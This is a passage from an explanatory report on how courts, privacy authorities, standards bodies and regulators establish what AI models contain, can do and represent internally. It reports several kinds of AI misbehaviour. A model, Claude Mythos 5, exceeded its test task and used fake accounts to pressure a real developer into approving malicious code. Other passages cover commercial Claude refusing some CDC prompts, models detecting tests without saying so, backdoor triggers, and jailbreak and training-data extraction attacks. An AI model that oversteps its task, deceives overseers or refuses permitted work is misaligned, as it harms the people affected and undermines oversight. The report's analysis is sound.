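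Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a long story that the judge could not read. They could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help. Judges' accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

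The verified quotations probably explain much of this success. A debater with the right answer could find a real passage to support it, and the judge didn't have to trust either side's account of the story. However, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but not reliably when the judge lacked skill, as in mathematics. In those cases, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

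More recent studies of AI debate also have mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI. But in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna had one model defend a true answer and another defend a false one, with no source to check. The judge model often chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

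A dishonest debater can also hide an error in a long argument. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, which leaves the judge to weigh a vague objection against a detailed case. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one side breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win this way, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

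Human experts are also tempted to win by argument alone, and AI can now help them do it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. They did not test judges in court, who hear both sides and must give reasons. Still, an expert could rehearse with such a system for weeks before a joint hearing, and would not have to disclose the rehearsal under rules that cover only the data and methods behind an opinion.

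Goldman's ratio shows how much this could matter. Suppose two experts argue equally well, and the one who is right wins 80% of the time. A judge who began undecided should then be 80% confident in the winner. Now suppose one side has much better coaching and wins 80% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If that side wins, the judge should be only about 57% confident that it is right, although the hearing may have sounded just as convincing.

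Equal access to coaching would help, but the judge can't easily check whether the two sides had it. It is safer to use the hearing to work out exactly what the experts disagree about, then settle that with a test of the model. A persuasive expert can still influence which test the judge orders, but not its result.

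## Data protection authorities and standards bodies

Data protection authorities can investigate what a model contains without waiting for anyone to sue. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers personal data, meaning information about identified or identifiable people. If a model's weights contain personal data, whoever holds the model has duties under the GDPR, and people can demand that the holder correct or delete their data. If the weights contain none, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, though it may still apply to its training and outputs. The authorities face much the same factual question as the courts in Munich and London, but they have mostly answered it in general opinions.

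### Mia Müller in pieces

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, took the position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The paper concluded from this that a company could keep a model on its server without any data protection duties for the model itself. It also concluded that people could demand corrections to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model, and that if a developer had trained a model unlawfully, others could still lawfully use it.

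The argument is based on tokens, the fragments into which a program cuts text before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many other words. According to the HmbBfDI, the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"), which is a fact about German rather than about anyone named Mia Müller. The HmbBfDI contrasted tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

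The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A text file also consists of fragments that mean nothing individually, yet a file with someone's medical history is still personal data because it fixes the order of the letters. A model can fix the order of tokens through its probabilities, which it calculates from all the preceding text in the prompt. After "Mü" alone, it can draw only on general patterns of German, but after a person's name, town and employer, it may assign a very high probability to each digit of that person's phone number. The HmbBfDI also argued that nobody can ever fully reconstruct the training data from a model. Like the London expert's comparison of file sizes, this doesn't rule out reconstructing part of the data.

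The HmbBfDI's argument about effort was stronger. Under the Court of Justice's case law, information is personal data only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI argued that extraction attacks take expertise, may break German law, and produce text that the attacker can verify only against training data, which is rarely public. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200, but that covered only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of data. These are real obstacles for an ordinary user, but they vary between models and shrink as tools improve, which is a reason to judge each model separately. Some attempts also need no expertise. According to *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), chatbot users can extract training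 data with prompts as simple as "Who is…".

The Hamburg commissioner (HmbBfDI) seems to have changed its position. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), it warned Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. That doesn't strictly contradict the earlier paper, because data can influence a model without being recoverable from it. But Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, reports, relying on two independent sources, that the HmbBfDI expressly gave up its old view at a court hearing in Cologne that year.

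### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. Under the rules, the Board had at most 14 weeks to answer once the file was complete. The Board drew on published research, including Zhang and colleagues' paper on membership inference, and did not test any models.

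The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was that authorities must decide case by case. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these are true:

1. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
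2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

When authorities assess whether a model is anonymous, they have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the available technology. They may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can use and one that only a company's employees can use, so anonymity doesn't depend on the weights alone. The Munich judges, by contrast, held that a work can be in a model however difficult it is to extract.

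The Board gave no figure for "insignificant", but it said the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person the data is about. If the training data mentions 100 million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, 100 of them will be exposed on average. The risk is also unlikely to be equal for everyone, so a low average doesn't satisfy the Board's test. A model may hold almost nothing about most people and a great deal about a few, just as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books but nearly all of *1984*.

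### What the developer must be able to show

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, developers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the law. The EDPB expects a developer who calls a model anonymous to keep records of:

- the sources of the training data and the steps taken to remove personal data
- the attacks the developer considered and the measures against them
- the ratio of training data to parameters and its effect on the model
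- every test, including who ran it, when, how and with what result
- any risk assessment and any advice from the company's data protection officer

If the authority can't confirm from this material that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. In the London case, Getty had the burden of proof, and the judge found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs. Before a data protection authority, a similar lack of evidence could count against the developer. But that decision would show only that the developer had failed to prove its claim, not that the model contains personal data.

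Pesch defends this burden because developers disclose so little that courts and authorities often can't assess the risks themselves. She wants developers to back their claims with their own studies, which is reasonable because they have the weights and the training data. But a developer who must prove that nothing leaks also has a reason to choose weak tests. The Board partly anticipated this problem when it warned that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

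Membership inference is an example of a test that is too easy to pass. It is on the Board's list of possible attacks, but it works badly on large language models, so a model may pass only because the attack was weak. To show whether it was, the developer could add data about invented people to the training data and check whether the attack detects them.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the opinion into a practical method in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for warning signs, such as duplicated or unusual records, many parameters for the amount of data, or the absence of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence training. In most cases the developer then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL warns that a quick test can prove memorisation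 but can't rule it out.

The CNIL's examples include leaks that would not matter in a copyright case. One involves a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits. Because the training data contains few patients from some areas, an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those patients has cancer, even if the model never outputs a medical record. Copyright cases have mostly concerned famous works that appear many times in the training data, but in data protection, the person at greatest risk may be someone whose record is unlike any other.

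The CNIL accepts that a developer can sometimes build a system around a model that fails the test, with safeguards robust enough that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The developer must always test that system against attacks.

### Identifiable to whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. After a Spanish bank collapsed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, asked shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, found that the agency should have told the commenters about this. The CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that pseudonymised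 data might not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it relates to. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so its duty to inform them did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data the same way. Suppose a model has memorised diagnoses next to patient codes. The weights might then be personal data for the developer, who has the list of names, but not for a company that has only downloaded the model. This somewhat supports Hamburg's point about access to the training data. The support is much weaker if the model prints a name and address, because anyone can read them.

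Another part of the ruling weakens Hamburg's argument. The Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expressed it, so the authority did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to conclude that they related to the people who wrote them. If a model can reproduce someone's forum post word for word, it is hard to argue that it has learned only patterns of language.

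In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly to reduce legal uncertainty for developers who train on public data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The proposal would also amend the definition of personal data to state that information is not personal for a holder who can't reasonably identify the person it relates to.

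### A fine without a finding

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of training ChatGPT's models without first identifying a legal basis, failing to report a data breach, informing people poorly and not checking users' ages. None of these charges required the Garante to decide whether the models' weights contained personal data.

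On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it was still responsible for violations completed before that recognition, but the court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland.

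The court decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. After the judgment, the Garante temporarily removed the text of its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), from its website.

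### The US Copyright Office and the courts

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that a model's weights can be copies of a work if the model has memorised a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. Like the Munich judges six months later, the Office reasoned that copied text in an output must come from the weights if the prompt did not supply it. Someone who copies such weights may infringe copyright even if they did not train the model.

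The Munich judges considered outputs for particular songs, but the Copyright Office relied on published research, court filings and more than 10,000 public comments, and ran no tests of its own. Its report therefore supports the claim that models can contain copies, but a copyright owner still has to prove that a particular model contains a particular work. The report also doesn't bind American courts.

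The table compares how the courts and agencies approach the question.

| Body | What has to be in the model | Does it matter how hard it is to get out? | Who loses if the evidence is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich court | A recognisable part of a work | No | The copyright owner, if the developer properly disputes the claim |
| London court | A copy, even if only briefly | Not decided | The copyright owner |
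| EDPB | Information about an identifiable person | Yes | The developer |
| US Copyright Office | Substantial protected expression | No threshold given | Nobody, because the report decides no case |

A model could therefore contain a song under the Munich court's test and still be anonymous under the EDPB's, if it has memorised nothing else and the lyrics identify nobody.

### How standards get written

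A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for AI. National standards bodies nominate experts, who draft a text, circulate it for comments and revise it. They aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group. The national bodies then vote, and a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process often takes about three years.

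The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not need an international vote to issue AI guidance. Its staff and outside co-authors write a document, usually publish a draft for comment, and then decide what to change.

None of these standards bodies has ruled on what a particular model contains, and their standards are not designed for that. ISO and IEC published their main standard on AI terminology in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Their 2023 standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and a company can meet all of them even if its model can reproduce the text of a novel.

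NIST has come closest to addressing memorisation. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in March 2025, distinguishes between reconstructing training data, inferring whether a record was in it, and copying the model. In January 2026 NIST also published draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests of language models. Such guidance can make two laboratories' results comparable, but it does not replace testing the model.

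The European standards meant to support the EU's AI Act are late. The European Commission ordered them in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures in the hope of finishing by the end of 2026. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standards cover. These parts concern high-risk AI systems and include risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity standard may require protection against attacks that reveal training data, but it won't establish whether a given chatbot has memorised someone's address.

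Shared definitions alone would help, because lawyers and engineers use the same words differently. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, "extraction" involves prompting, while the EDPB uses the word particularly for deducing data from the model itself with little or no querying. NIST uses "model extraction" to mean stealing the model. "Memorisation" requires a near-exact copy in *The Files Are in the Computer*, but Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) note in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, deliberately includes reproductions of the meaning. Two experts could therefore agree in a joint statement that a model "has not memorised" a person's data and mean different things.

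Shared software can specify a method more completely than a written standard can, because everyone runs the same code. The CNIL is developing a library of privacy tests for AI models with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners, according to the CNIL's *PANAME*. The partners planned to spend 18 months on it and to publish at least part of the code. Experts using the library would have to make fewer of the choices that can cause two honest experts' results to differ tenfold. Courts and authorities would still have to decide which results matter legally.

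### Do companies control the committees?

Critics argue that companies write the standards meant to restrain them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it identified on the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. This is a serious concern because drafting takes years of meetings, and companies can more easily pay people to attend than charities or universities can. The vote by national bodies is only a partial safeguard, since they vote on a text that the committee's members wrote.

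A majority of seats doesn't prove that companies get the text they want. A consultation that the BfDI held in 2025 on personal data in language models provides some indirect evidence. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work at the BfDI, evaluated 30 submissions, about 16 of them from companies and associations. One of these associations, which represents Germany's digital industry, objected to the idea that models "contain" personal data (BVDW 2025). Yet only a sixth of the answers stated that models are always anonymous. Another sixth stated that they never are, and two-thirds favoured judging the risk in each case. At least 11 of the roughly 16 companies and associations therefore did not claim that models are always anonymous.

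The consultation is weak evidence about committees, however, because participants wrote separately and did not have to negotiate a common text. A case-by-case test may also suit companies, since it lets each one argue that its own model is safe. Companies also don't all want the same thing. The 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy had four authors, two of whom worked for a company that sold protection against attacks on AI. That company had no obvious interest in making those attacks look harmless.

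Checking a standard's technical choices is more useful than counting its authors. Suppose a committee decided that only matches of at least 50 tokens count as memorisation. It would have a good scientific reason, because shorter matches are more likely to occur by chance, but the choice would also make every developer's model look better. The standard could avoid this problem by requiring testers to report results for several match lengths, along with the match rate for text the model has never seen. An adjudicator could then see how much the committee's choice affected the result.

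## Disputes about what a model can do

One success proves that a model can do a task, but failures don't prove that it can't. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or given up too soon. Some models also distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested.

How much a failure proves depends on the testers' skill at elicitation. Let *e* be the probability that they would get a success from a model that has the ability. If an adjudicator starts out undecided and the testers then fail, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

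(1 − *e*) ÷ (2 − *e*)

An adjudicator might start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a disputed ability. If testers who would find the ability 90% of the time when it is present fail to find it, that chance falls to about 9%. If the testers would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 41%, so their failure should hardly change the adjudicator's mind. A known-answer test can estimate how often testers find an ability that is present. The organiser trains a model to show some ability only when the prompt contains a password, then counts how often testers who don't know the password find the ability.

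Successes need checking too. If the solution was in the training data, the model may have memorised it, and if a person gave hints, some of the credit belongs to that person. A single success also doesn't show that the model is reliable.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player works out the rules and the goal by making moves, and is scored on how few moves it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

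The two setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them in detail for the previous version of the model. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. The table shows some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before each move.

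| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Two experts could therefore testify honestly, one that a model scored 17.5% on a benchmark and the other that the same model scored 99.9% on it. The lower score came from the standard runs, which cost more than the adapted ones at every setting.

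OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a larger gap when it ran GPT-6 Astra with both setups.

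Most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the model, because Sol had the same two settings and still reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. The Next Web's headline when Astra came out, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right.

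Which score an adjudicator should use depends on the question they have to decide. ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies because they all get the same minimal interface, which is a good reason to use it in a dispute about which of two models is better. A customer who wants to know what a product will do needs a test with the product's own settings. The highest genuine score matters most to a body worried about a dangerous ability, because people who want to misuse a model can also build a better harness. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and advises reading those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

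### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

An advertised accuracy figure is a claim about how often a product is right, so one success can't prove it. The American company Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, brought a complaint against Workado in April 2025.

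Workado advertised that its tool was 98% accurate on all types of text and that it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. The National Law Review reports that in independent tests the tool was right about just 53% of general-purpose content, which the agency compared to a coin toss. Both percentages could be correct if the tool did very well on academic abstracts and badly on everything else. The advertisement would still be misleading, because the 98% claim covered all types of text.

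The comparison with a coin toss may be unfair, however. Inside Global Tech (2025) describes the complaint's figure as the tool's accuracy on non-academic text generated by AI. If the testers used only AI-generated text, 53% is the share that the tool caught, and to judge the tool a court would also need to know how often it flags human writing. If it flags 1% of human texts, a positive result is 53 times as probable for an AI text as for a human one, which makes it useful evidence. If it flags half of them, the ratio is about 1.06, and a positive result is almost no evidence.

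The FTC could avoid this question because American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Workado would have had to produce evidence for its claim of 98% accuracy. It settled instead, so no judge examined the independent test. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, which the FTC says must show that a product is as accurate as the company claims. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could presumably sell a detector that is 53% accurate if it advertised that figure.

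The rule puts the burden of proof on the company that makes the claim and has the best access to the evidence. It would suit a developer's claim that its model can't do something dangerous, provided the evidence included serious attempts to make the model do it.

### Could Anthropic switch off a deployed model?

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, was partly about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply chain risk. This determination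 excluded its products from the department's systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the determination in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first challenge in August. Her decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), sets out the technical evidence. The government's case for the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The government's record did not explain how Anthropic would technically do any of this.

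Anthropic's evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its business with the public sector. He made several specific claims:

- Anthropic only supplies the model, to the department or its main contractor, and can't access, change or shut it down afterwards.
- A deployed model is static and doesn't degrade by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
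- Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't intervene.
- The department and outside cloud companies test every new model before anyone uses it in operations.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and its position changed within a week. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his 24 March declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. Lin concluded it was undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models.

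An Anthropic executive supplied the evidence for this finding, and no neutral engineer inspected the systems. The finding is still fairly trustworthy because the department and its contractors, who run those systems, had every reason to look for a hidden connection and dropped the claim without showing one. The finding applies only to Claude Gov on national security systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

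Tests can't fully show whether Anthropic could sabotage a new version of Claude. The department's testers use prompts that resemble real work, but a saboteur could train a model to misbehave only after an unusual phrase that no tester would try. Any other developer could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was whether the department trusted the company.

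Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. Anthropic had argued openly for its restrictions and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The day after the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin held that the law in her case covers covert acts by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also held that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

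The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber".

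A developer's choices can get in a customer's way. In a small example from the record, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts disagree less about the facts than their results suggest, much like the courts in London and Munich. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. "Altering the model" can mean changing a copy that is already running, which the evidence shows Anthropic could not do. It can also mean deciding how the next version will behave, which every developer does. An adjudicator should decide which meaning the law requires before hearing the technical evidence.

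Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law is also about intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her view, stating that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition.

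Both cases may continue. After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In the other case, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

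### When a contract depends on "general intelligence"

Microsoft and OpenAI once planned to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human abilities. They agreed to this in October 2025. Before then, OpenAI's board could decide by itself. Verification would have ended OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, so both companies had a large financial interest in the panel's decision.

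The panel would have had trouble with the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, someone has to decide which jobs count, whether to compare the system with an average worker or an expert, and how often it may fail. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Two experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

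According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is open-ended. By then the panel mattered much less, since Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their agreement in April 2026 so that the revenue payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. This was sensible because they could set a date and a sum of money much more precisely than they could define general intelligence.

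In February 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in California and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early version of AGI, but they also called it incomplete, so the paper was weak support. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court ruled on the point. His later federal case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, was mainly about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, which a court can decide without deciding what OpenAI's models can do.

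### Regulators that can run their own tests

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The amount of computation is much easier to establish than a capability. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

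A developer can try to rebut the presumption with substantiated arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. If the Commission isn't convinced, the extra duties apply. As under the EDPB's anonymity test, the developer bears the burden of proof and has a reason to choose weak tests. Low benchmark scores from a single harness should not be enough. Even GPT-6 Astra would have looked poor at puzzle games on the standard harness with low reasoning effort. The Commission could ask for the best result from several harnesses and a known-answer test of the developer's elicitation.

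The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to its capability, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Act partly addresses this by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then classify the model as having systemic risk even if it is below the computation threshold. An alert must give reasons, but it is grounds for investigation and does not establish that the model has a dangerous ability.

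The Commission can demand documents from the developer. It can also evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel, and can require access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

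These powers would have solved some of the problems in the court cases. Getty and GEMA had to work mostly with what the public could use, and the news publishers had to search OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's machines. An expert appointed by the Commission could choose the harness and the prompts. With enough access, the expert could also switch off the output filters and train the model briefly on examples of a task, which often brings out abilities that prompting alone does not.

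Some governments test models without such legal powers. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

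The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look worse, so it matters that others can check the result. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power, including DeepSeek, can repeat the DeepSeek half of the test. The 94% is strong evidence because it counts successful jailbreaks, which a better test could not undo. The 8% for the American models is weaker evidence because the other attempts failed, and a jailbreak that works well on one company's model may work poorly on another's. To compare the models fairly, testers would have to look for the most effective jailbreak for each one, with the same time and budget.

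## Disputes about what a model represents internally

In July 2026 an AI model attacked real people during a government safety test, and investigators then had to work out whether it had internally represented those people as real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

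AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning and its answers therefore suggest different beliefs, and more transcripts of the same kind won't show which belief guided the attacks. The difference matters because clearer instructions might be enough for a model that mistakes people for simulations, but not for one that makes excuses.

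People try to settle disputes about a model by making claims about what it represents internally, beyond what it says. A model may have information it doesn't mention, pursue an objective it conceals, or recognise that someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives an example of the first kind, from AISI's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use without using that distinction in its work.

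### Three ways to look inside

As a model processes a text, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer, called activations. These change from one prompt to the next, while the weights stay the same. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, mostly examine activations. An expert witness would probably use one of three methods.

- **Probes.** A probe is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results to give a score for a property such as deception. It can mislead by picking up something that merely accompanied the property in the examples.
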